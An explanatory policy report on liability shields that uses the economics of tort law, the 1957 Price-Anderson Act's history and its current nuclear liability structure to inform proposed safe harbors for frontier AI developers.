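# Liability limits for nuclear power and vaccines, and what they imply for AI safe harbors

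## What is a liability shield, and how can it change the care a firm takes?

A liability shield is a legal rule that reduces or removes what a firm would otherwise owe the people its activity injures. The United States Congress has twice created a large one for a single industry after firms said they would leave the market, or stay out of it, unless the law changed (an exit threat). In 1957 Congress limited the liability of the companies that build and run nuclear power plants, and in 1986 it moved most injury claims over childhood vaccines out of the ordinary courts. Legislators and researchers now propose similar shields for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These shields would protect developers from some lawsuits if they meet safety duties.

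Congress began requiring reactor operators to hold a federal license in 1954, three years before it capped their liability. The nuclear and vaccine laws can both be described as bargains in which an industry accepted regulation in return for a shield, but that order of events makes the description awkward for nuclear power. Whether such a bargain is a good one depends on how lawsuits affected safety before the shield.

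### What a lawsuit does

Tort law determines when an injured person can recover their losses from whoever caused the injury. Because lawsuits compensate victims, the liability system works as a kind of insurance for the public. It also deters accidents, because a firm that expects to pay for them has a reason to spend money on preventing them. In *Liability for Accidents*, the Harvard economist Shavell (2005) weighs both benefits against the expense of lawyers and courts and the time the parties spend.

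Under negligence, the ordinary rule in American law, a firm pays for harm it causes only if it failed to take reasonable care. Strict liability makes the firm pay even if it took reasonable care, and courts apply it mainly to unusually dangerous activities such as using explosives.

Defective products have rules of their own. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, a plaintiff generally has to show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective at the time, and that the defect caused the injury. Proof of carelessness is unnecessary. This was a change: the Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) traces it to the 1960s, and describes how many states began to limit what plaintiffs could recover in the 1980s. "Defective" covers more than factory mistakes such as a contaminated vial. A design-defect claim is a claim that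 a product was unsafe because of its design, even if the factory made it exactly as intended. For a manufacturer this is the more alarming kind, since the same argument reaches every unit it ever sold. (Lawyers often call all of this strict liability, but van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe it as a mix of standards, some of them close to negligence, which varies from state to state.)

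Tort law is mostly state law, so each state has its own version. Congress can override state tort law through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, including state lawsuits. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) distinguishes statutes that displace state law expressly from those that do so by implication. A state legislature can change only its own state's tort law.

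### Five kinds of shield

The word "shield" covers rules that do quite different things to victims and to firms.

- A liability cap is a ceiling on the total damages payable for one accident. Victims bear whatever lies above it, unless somebody else steps in.
- Channeling directs all claims for an accident to one party or one fund, whoever in the supply chain was at fault. Victims know where to go, and the maker of a faulty valve no longer has to worry about them.
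- An indemnity is a promise, here often by the government, to pay damages that another party owes. Victims keep their claims and taxpayers carry the cost.
- No-fault compensation pays injured people without proof that anyone was careless or that a product was defective. It becomes a shield when it takes the place of lawsuits instead of standing beside them.
- A safe harbor protects a firm from some lawsuits if the firm meets stated conditions, such as a certified safety standard. A firm that breaks the conditions is back in ordinary court.

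Real laws mix these kinds of shield. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which covers nuclear power, combined a cap on liability with a government indemnity for damages beyond what private insurance covered. It also channeled the money by protecting suppliers and builders under the same insurance and indemnity as the plant's operator.

The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 created a no-fault fund that an injured person generally has to apply to before suing a manufacturer. It also preempts some suits outright, including design-defect claims, and contains a modest safe harbor for manufacturers whose warnings follow federal requirements.

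### How much care a firm buys

Economists usually treat care as something a firm buys. The firm spends an amount *x* on precautions, and spending more lowers the probability *p(x)* of an accident that would do harm *h*. The best *x* for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*, the cost of precautions plus the expected harm. A strictly liable firm bears both costs, so it chooses that *x* out of self-interest. A negligence rule leads to the same choice if courts set the standard of reasonable care at that level. A firm that meets the standard owes nothing, while one that falls short owes the full harm, so meeting the standard is cheaper.

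Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of a dangerous activity they lead a firm to take on. Some accidents happen despite reasonable care. A careful firm pays for those under strict liability but not under negligence, so negligence gives it a reason to build too many plants.

All of this assumes that the firm can pay for the harm it causes. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that a firm has too little reason to prevent harms larger than its assets, because it cannot lose more than those assets. In the same way, someone with $30,000 will treat a $100,000 judgment as if it were a $30,000 one. Shavell's example of a firm is an electric utility with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. Such a utility may build a plant that it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on running it safely.

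Suppose an accident would cost $50 billion and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year. A precaution that costs $1 million a year would halve that chance. Each year, it would remove a 1 in 20,000 chance of losing $50 billion, which is worth $2.5 million, so society should want it.

Suppose a strictly liable firm with $10 billion in assets makes the decision, first without a shield and then with its liability capped at $500 million.

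| Who decides | Most it can lose | Yearly value of the precaution | Worth $1 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $50 billion | $2.5 million | Yes |
| The firm, no cap | $10 billion | $500,000 | No |
| The firm, $500 million cap | $500 million | $25,000 | No |

The firm would skip the precaution even without the cap, although the precaution is worth two and a half times its price. The effect of a cap on care is therefore measured by comparing the capped firm with the same firm uncapped, rather than with a hypothetical firm that could pay for all the harm it caused.

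The cap can still do harm. If the same precaution cost $100,000, only the uncapped firm would buy it. In this example, limited assets already lead the firm to skip precautions priced between $500,000 and $2.5 million that would be worth their price to society, and the cap leads it to skip those between $25,000 and $500,000 as well.

The table assumes strict liability. Shavell shows that the judgment-proof problem is milder under negligence, because a firm that takes proper care escapes liability altogether, whereas a strictly liable firm only lowers its odds of being liable. Suppose a court would treat omitting the precaution as negligent. The uncapped firm then compares the precaution's $1 million cost with its entire expected liability, a 1 in 10,000 chance of paying $10 billion, which is also $1 million. It breaks even, and a slightly richer firm would buy the precaution. Under the cap,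 expected liability drops to $50,000, so the firm would not buy it. For this precaution, then, a cap matters more under negligence than under strict liability.

Insurance can restore some of a firm's incentive to take care, but firms short of assets won't buy enough of it voluntarily. If the man with $30,000 insures against a $100,000 judgment, 70% of his premium covers losses he would never have had to bear. The law can require him to buy the insurance anyway. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) bases an argument for caps on this point, using nuclear power as a precedent and applying the argument to AI. A firm's solvency already limits what it can pay, so a cap set well above that limit, combined with compulsory insurance, can leave the firm with more at stake than it would have with no cap. In the example, suppose the cap is $30 billion and the firm must carry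 $30 billion of cover. An insurer that can verify the precaution is in place should charge about $1.5 million a year less, which makes the precaution worth its $1 million cost to the firm.

A lot hangs on "can see". If the insurer can't observe the firm's care and the policy covers everything, the firm in Shavell's model takes no care at all, since neither its premium nor its assets depend on it. (Whether anyone would sell $30 billion of cover is a separate problem.)

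Other shields also change a firm's incentive to take care. A free government indemnity compensates victims in full but affects the firm's incentives in roughly the same way as a cap. Channeling moves the incentive to the party that remains liable, which works if that party can supervise the rest of the supply chain. A no-fault fund financed by a flat charge per unit adds the cost of injuries to the product's price, but a maker that finds a safer design still pays the same charge.

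The model leaves out other reasons for a firm to take care. An accident can wreck a firm's own plant, its reputation and its managers' careers, and protection from lawsuits doesn't undo those losses. Shavell shows that buyers who can judge a product's risk push its maker toward care even without liability, because they pay less for a dangerous product. People who live downwind of a reactor can't exert that pressure. Families choosing vaccines are customers of a sort, but hardly any of them could compare the risks of two brands.

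The arithmetic above also leaves out benefits, which are the basis of a serious argument for a shield. Vaccinating one child also protects others, and the manufacturer can't charge them for that protection. A firm that pays for all the harm it causes but is paid for only part of the benefit may produce too little or leave the market. Van der Merwe and colleagues raise the same concern about AI. The argument is strongest when firms really would leave without a shield.

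### What regulation can replace

If the prospect of a lawsuit won't make the firm buy the $1 million precaution, a regulator can make it a condition of the firm's license, whatever the firm's assets. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is the better choice: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether it would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run. A rare, enormous accident is close to the textbook case for regulation, because the injurer couldn't pay for the harm.

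However, the substitute is only as good as the regulator's knowledge. To order a precaution, officials have to know that it exists, roughly what it costs and how much good it does. The firm's engineers may have known all three for years. Under strict liability, the state needs to know much less, because a court only has to measure the harm and the firm is left to find the cheapest way to avoid it.

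Van der Merwe and colleagues argue that rules may also fail to keep up with a fast-moving field, whereas a court can judge each case on its facts once harm has occurred. They concede that courts are slow too, since a claim can take years, and that most claims settle before a judgment others could learn from. They also worry that companies will gain undue influence over a central agency more easily than over many courts in many states. Even if the regulator is expert, a firm that only has to follow safety rules does not pay for the harm that happens anyway, so it still has too much reason to enter a dangerous business.

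The usual advice is therefore to use both regulation and liability. In Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, regulation falls short because the regulator lacks information, liability falls short because firms may escape suit or be unable to pay, and the two together generally do better than either alone. In the running example, the regulator might order the $1 million precaution but not know about a $100,000 device that would halve the remaining risk. The device is worth $250,000 a year to the uncapped firm, which buys it, but only $12,500 to the capped firm, which doesn't. Regulation therefore makes up for the lost incentive only for the precaution the regulator knew about.

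American courts treat a breach of a safety rule as strong evidence of negligence, and they normally treat compliance as evidence of care but not as a complete defense. A safe harbor turns compliance into a defense. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that this would weaken a firm's reasons to go beyond the rules and could stop safety practice from developing in a field as young as AI. They also say that under current negligence law, a firm may avoid investigating its own risks for fear that plaintiffs will obtain the records. A safe harbor that required the investigation might help. The merits of a conditional shield therefore depend heavily on its conditions, and on whether anyone enforces and updates them.

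The nuclear and vaccine laws raise three questions. The first is whether the firms' threat to leave was credible. If they would have stayed anyway, the public gave up some deterrence and got nothing for it. The second is whether the shield came with new duties that somebody actually carried out. The third is whether safety suffered. The arithmetic can't settle this, because a shield would have reduced care less at a firm whose assets already fell far short of the harm it could do.

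## What did nuclear firms threaten in 1956 and 1957, and what regulation did they accept?

Until 1954 the federal government had a monopoly on nuclear reactors and their fuel. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors if they held a license from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a federal agency whose job also included making nuclear weapons and encouraging a nuclear industry. The government had been its own insurer, but private owners would need to buy insurance, and insurers weren't selling enough of it.

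Francis McCune, who managed General Electric's atomic business, raised the problem while Congress was still writing the 1954 act. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker 1984), a history of early nuclear regulation, describes his testimony to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the senators and representatives who oversaw the AEC. McCune warned that a major accident could cost more than any contractor or insurer owned. He wanted firms to buy whatever insurance the market offered and the government to cover losses above that. He admitted that this request was awkward given industry's demand for less government control.

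Congress put the question off because the committee had no data on insurance and nobody would need cover until the first private reactor started up, years later. The 1954 act instead made reactor owners, who leased their nuclear material from the AEC, promise to hold the government harmless for any damage the material caused.

### How much the insurers would cover

In early 1955 the AEC gave ten insurance executives security clearances to study its records. They reported in June that a catastrophe was unlikely but would be more serious than any then known in industry. No single company could insure against it alone, so the insurers formed three pools. By May 1956 they expected to offer about $60–65 million of cover for each reactor site. They had never offered any other industry more than $15 million, and they felt they had done their part.

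The AEC's own damage estimates were soon well above $60 million. Commissioner Willard Libby gave the Joint Committee the first estimates in May 1956, for an accident that released all the radioactive material in the reactor. In June, the AEC gave higher estimates for larger plants.

The largest estimate came in March 1957, in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known by its report number, WASH-740. According to its abstract, the study calculated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a typical reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat. According to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter, the reactor was assumed to be 30 miles upwind of a major city, and the "large" plants of the day produced only 100 to 200 megawatts of electricity. The worst case was 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries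 and $7 billion in property damage.

| Date of estimate | Size of plant | Worst-case property damage |
|---|---|---|
| May 1956 | 100 megawatts of heat (about 25 of electricity) | $50–200 million |
| June 1956 | 100 megawatts of electricity | $130–600 million |
| June 1956 | 200 megawatts of electricity | $180–900 million |
| March 1957 (WASH-740) | 500 megawatts of heat (about 125 of electricity) | Up to $7 billion |

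General Electric was to build the 200-megawatt Dresden station for the Chicago utility Commonwealth Edison. Private insurance would have covered between a fifteenth and a third of the property damage from a total release there based on the June 1956 figures, and less than 1% based on the WASH-740 figure.

The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely, but the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* points out that the study did not properly calculate the probability. An insurer needs both the size of a loss and its frequency to set a premium, and WASH-740 gave little more than a judgment about the frequency. Its $7 billion loss estimate is best read as an upper limit, because it described the worst case under harsh assumptions rather than a likely accident.

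### What the firms told Congress

In 1955 the industry was unworried about the lack of insurance, or at least divided over it. Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison in New York, told the Joint Committee that it would not delay his company's reactor. He said the plant would not pose any risk for three or four years, and he expected insurers to have found a solution by then. But he thought it might deter smaller companies.

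When the AEC asked firms for their views later that year, General Electric, Commonwealth Edison and a public power district wanted government cover promptly. Westinghouse, Detroit Edison, Yankee Atomic and Consolidated Edison were willing to wait. In January 1956 a panel that the Joint Committee had asked to study the industry's growth concluded that a lack of insurance could not stop any substantial project for another two or three years. The panel regarded a federal insurance program as a threat to private enterprise and wanted it only as a last resort.

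By March 1956 the mood had changed. At a closed seminar that month, Searing said that Consolidated Edison would build its reactor but would not fuel it until somebody solved the insurance problem. Other utilities said they wouldn't even start construction. In public, Commonwealth Edison's chairman, Willis Gale, argued that everyone would benefit from atomic power and asked "why not have the risk shared by all the people through the Federal Government?" Philip Sporn of American Gas and Electric said the problem was circular, because insurers needed experience with working reactors before they could offer more cover, and utilities could not supply that experience without it.

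The strongest threats came from the manufacturers. In *Limiting Liability*, Welch (1986) reports that a Westinghouse vice president testified that his company would not build even a test reactor without protection from public liability. A General Electric representative, she writes, said "categorically" that his company would leave the nuclear field, and stop work on Dresden, unless Congress limited liability. Welch worked for the U.S. Public Interest Research Group and criticized the law. Her account of the testimony is second-hand and gives no dates for it.

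Brown's (2021) *Legislative History of Government Contractor Indemnification Under the Price-Anderson Act*, written for a group of energy contractors that benefit from the law, gives a more sober account. It reports that Charles Weaver of Westinghouse testified on May 16, 1956, and McCune the next day. Brown was interested in government contracts, and the complaints he reports are mostly practical. Weaver, for example, objected that the indemnities in Westinghouse's naval reactor contracts depended on available funds and did not cover its suppliers. Brown also says Congress acted because private firms might withdraw from the nuclear program altogether, so the two accounts agree that the threat mattered.

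The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) never tested the threat. Its staff said in January 1956 that the case for government cover depended on whether industry would go ahead without it. A few months later, according to the minutes of an AEC meeting, its general counsel said the agency's draft bill was based on the assumption that companies needed protection beyond private insurance to encourage them to build. Commissioner Harold Vance told the Joint Committee in June that the reactor program would be delayed without a bill, but he didn't say that it would end.

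### Why there was a ceiling

The utilities at the March seminar wanted complete indemnification, and the AEC was ready to provide it. Its bill would have required the government to pay all claims beyond what private insurance covered, with no upper limit. AEC staff argued that any ceiling would be arbitrary and might leave victims without full compensation.

Senator Clinton Anderson, the Joint Committee's chairman and a former insurance executive, wanted a ceiling. The committee's staff director, James Ramey, suggested $500 million because it was halfway between zero and a billion. Anderson accepted the number and explained that a "blank check" might not get through a Congress worried about the budget. Libby's May estimates helped his case because they seemed to show that $500 million was plenty. The committee kept the figure after the AEC raised its estimates, and again after WASH-740.

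An unlimited government indemnity would have met the firms' demand for protection at least as well as a cap. The cap, which leaves victims unpaid after a very large accident, came from Anderson's judgment about budget politics. Someone who believes all the testimony behind the exit threat can therefore still think the cap was unnecessary.

Representative Chet Holifield of California was the only committee member to dissent. He pointed out that "hardheaded insurance companies" had refused to cover reactors in full, and took this as a sign that the country was gambling with lives as well as money. He wanted the first reactors to be on isolated government land. Johnson (1990), in *Nuclear Power and the Price-Anderson Act*, notes that Holifield dissented again in 1957 but defended the law in the 1960s, apparently because he thought the industry had behaved responsibly.

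### The public-power alternative

Holifield's rival plan, a bill he sponsored with Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee, directed the AEC to build and run several prototype power reactors itself. Democrats on the Joint Committee feared that the United States was falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union, and they doubted that private companies would catch up. Holifield enjoyed the industry's discomfort, saying at a 1955 hearing that firms that had loudly promoted private enterprise were "suddenly becoming a little coy."

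The Senate passed the Gore-Holifield bill on July 12, 1956. The Eisenhower administration opposed it, and on July 24 the House sent it back to committee by 203 votes to 191, with Democrats from coal states joining the Republicans. The Democratic leadership then refused to bring up the indemnity bill, which their floor leader had called a matter of vital concern to "the big fellows." Congress adjourned without passing either bill.

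### Would the firms have left?

The threat was worth taking seriously because General Electric and Westinghouse also made turbines, motors and household appliances, and they could have lost all of those businesses to liability from one reactor accident. Under what is called the judgment-proof problem, a firm with few assets may build anyway because it has little to lose from a ruinous judgment, whereas a rich firm with a small nuclear division has good reason to stay away.

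Some suppliers had even less reason to stay. A company that makes valves for many industries loses almost nothing by refusing one reactor order. Johnson says protecting small companies like this was one of the main reasons for extending the shield to everyone in the supply chain.

There is a little evidence that suppliers complained more than they refused to supply parts. At a later hearing, recorded in the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Indemnity and Reactor Safety* (1962), members asked about damage to the reactor site itself, which suppliers were still not protected against. An AEC official replied that he knew of no supplier who had withheld components because of this gap. But this is weak evidence, because the exposure was much smaller than that for injury to the public, and suppliers could deal with it in their contracts.

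The main reason for doubt is that firms were already investing in reactors without an indemnity law. By June 1956, the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of firms led by Detroit Edison, had spent $8 million on a reactor near Detroit and planned to break ground on August 8. The indemnity bill failed at the end of July, but the AEC still approved the project's construction permit that summer. Mazuzan and Walker conclude that there was still time before the lack of a law might make reactor owners retreat.

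A company could keep building for years without facing the uninsured risk, because an empty reactor can't release radiation. The risk would begin only when it loaded fuel. Searing's version of the threat matched this timing and is the most believable one on record. Carrying it out would still have been expensive, since Consolidated Edison would have owned a finished plant that earned nothing. Stopping work on Dresden, as General Electric threatened to do, would have hurt General Electric sooner, by upsetting a large customer and giving up a lead in a market it hoped to dominate. Congress acted before either company had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

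Private utilities feared government competition, and refusing to build reactors would have strengthened Holifield's case for a government program, so leaving would have hurt them. The manufacturers were in a different position, because a government program would still need someone to design and supply the reactors. They could have done that work as AEC contractors, often with a government indemnity, as Westinghouse already did for the Navy. The administration's policy depended on private reactors, so it had a strong motive to believe the firms' threat to leave, whether or not it was true.

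Companies probably needed some liability protection to get large private reactors running on schedule. The claim that the whole industry would have abandoned nuclear power without it is much weaker. Del  ays, a smaller program and more government-owned reactors all seem more likely than no American nuclear power.

### The same threat, later

Congress wrote the 1957 law to last ten years. According to Welch, Congress expected the industry to be confident enough by the mid-1960s to accept the risk. But before both ten-year extensions, industry witnesses testified that commercial nuclear power was not viable without the limit.

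By then the claim applied only to new plants. Johnson notes that plants licensed before the law's first expiry date would have kept their protection even if Congress had let it lapse, so a refusal to renew couldn't have driven them out of business. Reitze and Rowe (1987), in *The Price-Anderson Act*, predicted no new private construction without a renewal. They also reported that no utility had ordered a plant for seven years with the law in force, which suggests that by the 1980s costs and public opinion mattered more than the law's protection.

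Industry made a stronger claim in the 1970s, when opponents asked the Supreme Court to strike down the cap, which could have removed existing plants' protection. The industry's trade association warned of shutdowns, and Babcock & Wilcox, a reactor manufacturer, warned of a possible "mass exodus." A shutdown seems unlikely as a first response, because the owner of a finished plant has already spent the money to build it and would lose years of income by closing it. Manufacturers had less to lose by leaving, so their warning was more plausible. The Court upheld the cap, so once again no firm had to decide whether to carry out its threat.

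The best natural test of threats to leave came in 1987, when the government's authority to sign new indemnity agreements lapsed for a year. Brown reports that the University of California still renewed its contracts to run Los Alamos and two other national laboratories, and two more contractors renewed theirs. General Electric turned down a contract for a nuclear power system. All of these contractors could still get a less complete indemnity under another law, so the episode shows how firms respond to thinner protection but is only weak evidence of how they would respond to none. Even so, it suggests that some threats to leave are sincere and others are bluffs, and firms with other business to protect may leave while others sign.

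### The Fermi reactor

When the indemnity bill failed in July 1956, a fight was just starting over the safety of the Detroit Edison group's Enrico Fermi reactor project. The reactor was a fast breeder, which uses fast-moving neutrons and makes at least as much fuel as it consumes. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water. The site was on Lake Erie, 29 miles from Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo, about as far from a city as the imaginary reactor in WASH-740.

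The only American reactor of this type to have produced electricity was a small experimental machine in Idaho. In November 1955, part of its core melted during a test, in an incident that lasted about two seconds. The test was deliberately risky, and the operators had a plan to shut the reactor down quickly, but one of them misunderstood an order and used a slower method.

The AEC sent reactor proposals to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. On June 6, 1956, the panel wrote that there was not enough information to be sure the Fermi reactor could run at its planned site "without public hazard." It doubted that the necessary experiments would be finished before the company wanted to start the plant. Some members wanted a full prototype built at a remote site first. The panel did not say that the reactor was unsafe, and some members were fairly optimistic.

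AEC staff discussed the letter with panel members but kept it private. The public learned about it by accident. On June 28 AEC chairman Lewis Strauss was trying to convince a hostile House subcommittee that private industry was making progress, and he mentioned that he would attend the groundbreaking in August. The AEC had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day another commissioner, Murray, read the panel's conclusions into the record to support a request for more research money.

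Senator Anderson was furious that the Joint Committee had heard none of this, and on July 9 he demanded the letter. AEC officials replied that such advice was an internal matter while an application was pending, and they worried that releasing the letter would set a precedent. They had some reason to withhold it, since the staff and the panel often settled their differences by adding conditions to a permit, and one letter could mislead. But the AEC was both promoting the reactor and judging its safety, and outsiders could not check how it weighed the two.

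### What the 1957 act added

President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on September 2, 1957. Besides the cap and the indemnity, the act changed how the AEC licensed reactors, in ways that closely matched the issues in the Fermi dispute. The safeguards panel had existed at the AEC's discretion, but the act made it permanent and required it to review every application for a power reactor license. The AEC had to publish the panel's report, except for classified material. It also had to hold a public hearing on each application, even if no one asked for one, whereas it had approved the Fermi permit without first holding a hearing.

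These changes mattered because a utility would now have to defend its reactor in public, with the panel's doubts on the record, and hearings could cause delay. The law also gave Congress a reason to continue its oversight. At the 1962 hearing, Representative Melvin Price, who had sponsored the indemnity bill in the House, said that the Joint Committee had reviewed the program and reactor safety every year since 1957. He joked that each approaching hearing set off a "flurry of action" at the AEC.

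Almost all of the new safety duties fell on the AEC, though. The act set no new engineering standard for reactors, and the AEC could reject the panel's advice. The companies' main duties under the act were to carry insurance and pay a fee for the government's indemnity.

### Was it a trade?

If the nuclear liability cap was a bargain for regulation, the companies should have accepted some safety duty in exchange for it. They had been subject to licensing since 1954, and accepting a license gave them the right to own a reactor, so licensing doesn't qualify.

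The 1957 licensing reforms are a better candidate for a bargain, but they came too late. As Mazuzan and Walker describe it, the bill that Anderson introduced in May 1956 dealt with insurance, indemnity and the limit on liability. By June the industry, the AEC and the Joint Committee had agreed on limited government help. The Fermi letter, which gave Congress its reason to reform licensing, became public only at the end of that month, after firms had won the argument for a shield. The reforms responded to a dispute between Congress and the AEC. They were attached to a bill the industry badly wanted, so companies had good reason to tolerate them, but that is a weak form of bargain.

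Nobody had promised nuclear firms a liability shield in return for accepting licensing in 1954. Consolidated Edison announced its reactor in 1955 while saying that it could manage without government cover, and a federal panel was still advising against a government program in January 1956. Some firms may still have entered the regulated industry expecting a shield to follow, since McCune had asked for protection before the licensing law passed and Congress had postponed his request without rejecting it. Such an expectation would give some support to the view that the 1954 law and the 1957 shield were two halves of a single bargain.

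In 1956 and 1957, the companies offered Congress to go on building reactors. The insurers, not the companies, asked for regulation in return for taking on risk. They were about to put some $60 million of their own money behind each plant. In their June 1955 report, they called it "absolutely necessary" that the safeguards panel or something like it continue, and that strict safety standards come before any license.

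## How does the Price-Anderson Act limit and pay for nuclear liability?

In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act capped liability for an accident at a large reactor at about $560 million, the sum of about $60 million in private insurance and $500 million in government indemnity. Reactor owners have since taken over the government's share, and the total has grown to about $16.3 billion. Together, the companies involved in an accident still cannot owe more than the amount the law requires the industry to provide.

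### Who pays, and in what order

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over reactor licensing from the AEC in the 1970s, makes insurance a condition of every power reactor's license. Under the U.S. Code, the owner of a reactor that can produce at least 100 megawatts of electricity must buy as much liability insurance as private insurers will sell on reasonable terms. According to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, that amount is now $500 million per site, regardless of how many reactors the site has.

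One pool of insurance companies, American Nuclear Insurers, writes all of these policies. It spreads the risk from a small number of plants over many companies and buys reinsurance from foreign pools and from a mutual insurer that the utilities own. In 2025 the average annual premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million.

The second layer of coverage comes from retrospective premiums, which reactor owners pay only after an accident. If the damage exceeds $500 million, the owner of every large reactor in the country owes an equal share of the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, regardless of whose reactor had the accident. If claims and legal costs exceed both layers, each owner also owes a surcharge of up to 5%, which raises the maximum to $165.9 million per reactor.

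The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) adds up the layers for one accident as follows.

| Source of money | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance at the damaged site | One policy | $0.5 billion |
| Retrospective premiums | 95 reactors × $158.0 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge | 95 reactors × $7.9 million | $0.75 billion |
| Total, which is also the cap | | About $16.3 billion |

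One of the 95 reactors, San Onofre Unit 1 in California, no longer operates but is still in the pool. The cap falls by about $166 million when a reactor leaves the pool and rises by the same amount when one joins.

Collecting the full premium for the second layer would take more than six years, at about $2.3 billion a year, because no owner has to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year. The federal government no longer insures the industry, but it could still lend it money if victims' claims came due sooner. The NRC could ask Congress for the money or, with Congress's approval, borrow it from the Treasury, and the owners would repay it with interest. The NRC can also guarantee the premium of an owner that fails to pay, and take a lien on its plant in return.

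### What happens above the cap

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $50 billion of damage. The site's insurance pays $0.5 billion, and the owners of the 95 reactors pay about $15.8 billion. The company whose reactor failed pays $165.9 million of the $15.8 billion, or about 0.3% of the damage, although it also loses its plant.

Nobody owes the remaining $33.7 billion. Under the statute, the NRC indemnifies only reactor owners whose required cover is below $560 million, which no longer includes the owner of any large reactor. The Congressional Research Service nonetheless describes the NRC as indemnifying reactor owners above the limit.

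Congress instead made a commitment to victims in 1975 and expanded it in 1988. If damage exceeds the cap, Congress is to review the accident and "take whatever action is determined to be necessary" to provide full and prompt compensation. Under the U.S. Code, the NRC surveys the damage and reports on it. Within 90 days of a court finding that claims may exceed the cap, the President sends Congress an estimate of the shortfall, suggested sources of money, and at least one plan for paying every valid claim. Special rules limit Senate debate on the plan to ten hours, so a minority can't filibuster it. Congress also kept the right to tax reactor owners to pay for the plan.

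These steps force a vote, but the act sets aside no money, and Congress could approve a smaller sum or nothing. If it approved nothing, and a court divided the $16.3 billion in proportion to losses, each victim would receive about a third of what they had lost. Homeowners couldn't recover the rest from their own insurance, because American property policies exclude nuclear accidents.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service. The Service calculates that the American cap for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because each of the three reactors would trigger its own round of premiums. Owners would then owe nearly $500 million for every American reactor, and about half the damage would still be above the cap.

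### Who gets protection, and where victims sue

The operator's insurance and the industry's premiums cover anyone who is liable, including the reactor's designer, a valve maker or a trucking company. Brown calls this the "omnibus" feature. Before 1957 the AEC's contractors had to negotiate indemnities at each level of the supply chain, with uneven results. The cap also applies to all defendants together, so once the fund runs out, victims can't collect the rest of their damages from a wealthy supplier.

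Members of the public can claim for injury, illness, death, property damage and the cost of living elsewhere during an evacuation. Separate insurance covers the owner's losses at the plant. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the NRC began requiring at least $1.06 billion of coverage at each site for making the reactor safe and cleaning up, because it feared owners might be unable to pay.

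Since 1988, suits over any nuclear accident have belonged in the federal court for the district where the accident happened, and a defendant can move a suit there from state court. Once that court finds that claims may exceed the cap, total payments above 15% of the cap, about $2.4 billion, need its approval. The court then adopts a plan for dividing the money, which must reserve some for illnesses that may appear years later.

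The judge applies the tort law of the state where the accident happened, unless it conflicts with the act. In 1966, Congress feared that differences between states would tie up valid claims for years after a major accident, but it met strong resistance to replacing state law with a single federal rule. As a compromise, according to Brown, it made the companies give up their main defenses after an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," a severe release that meets criteria set by the regulator. They can't argue that they were careful or that the victim was careless. They also can't argue that the victim sued too late, if the suit comes within three years of when the victim could have discovered the injury and its cause. Victims then have to prove only that the accident caused their losses, which makes this a form of no-fault compensation.

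For less serious releases, what a claimant has to prove depends on the region. Several federal appeals courts have held that a company is liable only if it broke federal radiation rules, so compliance is a complete defense. This works much like a safe harbor, although judges inferred it from federal control of nuclear safety and Congress never wrote it into the act. In a 2025 Missouri case, the appeals court for the Eighth Circuit disagreed. It let two sisters who were exposed to stored radioactive material sue under ordinary state standards of care, even if the companies had followed federal rules.

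In May 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. The federal government had told the Court that the ruling was wrong but did not need review yet. The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Leaves Door Open to State-Law-Based Tort Liability for Nuclear Licensees* (2026) counts three appeals courts that disagree with it, while Mondaq's *Supreme Court Leaves Price-Anderson Act Split In Place* counts five. Mondaq also warns that the uncertainty could discourage investment in new reactors, which is possible. However, the ruling leaves the cap and the supplier protection in place, so it affects who wins the smaller cases more than the cost of a catastrophe.

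### Economic and legal channeling

Lawyers call the American arrangement economic channeling. A victim can still sue the valve maker and win, but the money comes from the operator's insurance and the industry's premiums. Most other countries with nuclear power use legal channeling, which the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963 adopted. Under those treaties, only the operator is liable, whether or not it was careless, and victims can't sue suppliers. The operator can recover its payments only from a person who meant to cause the damage or from a supplier whose contract expressly allows it.

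Legal and economic channeling lead to similar payments for a victim whose claim fits within the fund. Under legal channeling, the victim doesn't have to work out which company was at fault. American law removes that burden only after an extraordinary nuclear occurrence. Legal channeling also gives suppliers more certainty, because they never have to appear in court. Economic channeling leaves state tort law in place, which made it easier to pass in Congress.

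Channeling liability to the operator and capping that liability are separate choices. Brown notes that Finland, Germany, Japan and Switzerland set no limit on nuclear liability. An operator in those countries can have to pay out everything it owns, even though its suppliers owe nothing.

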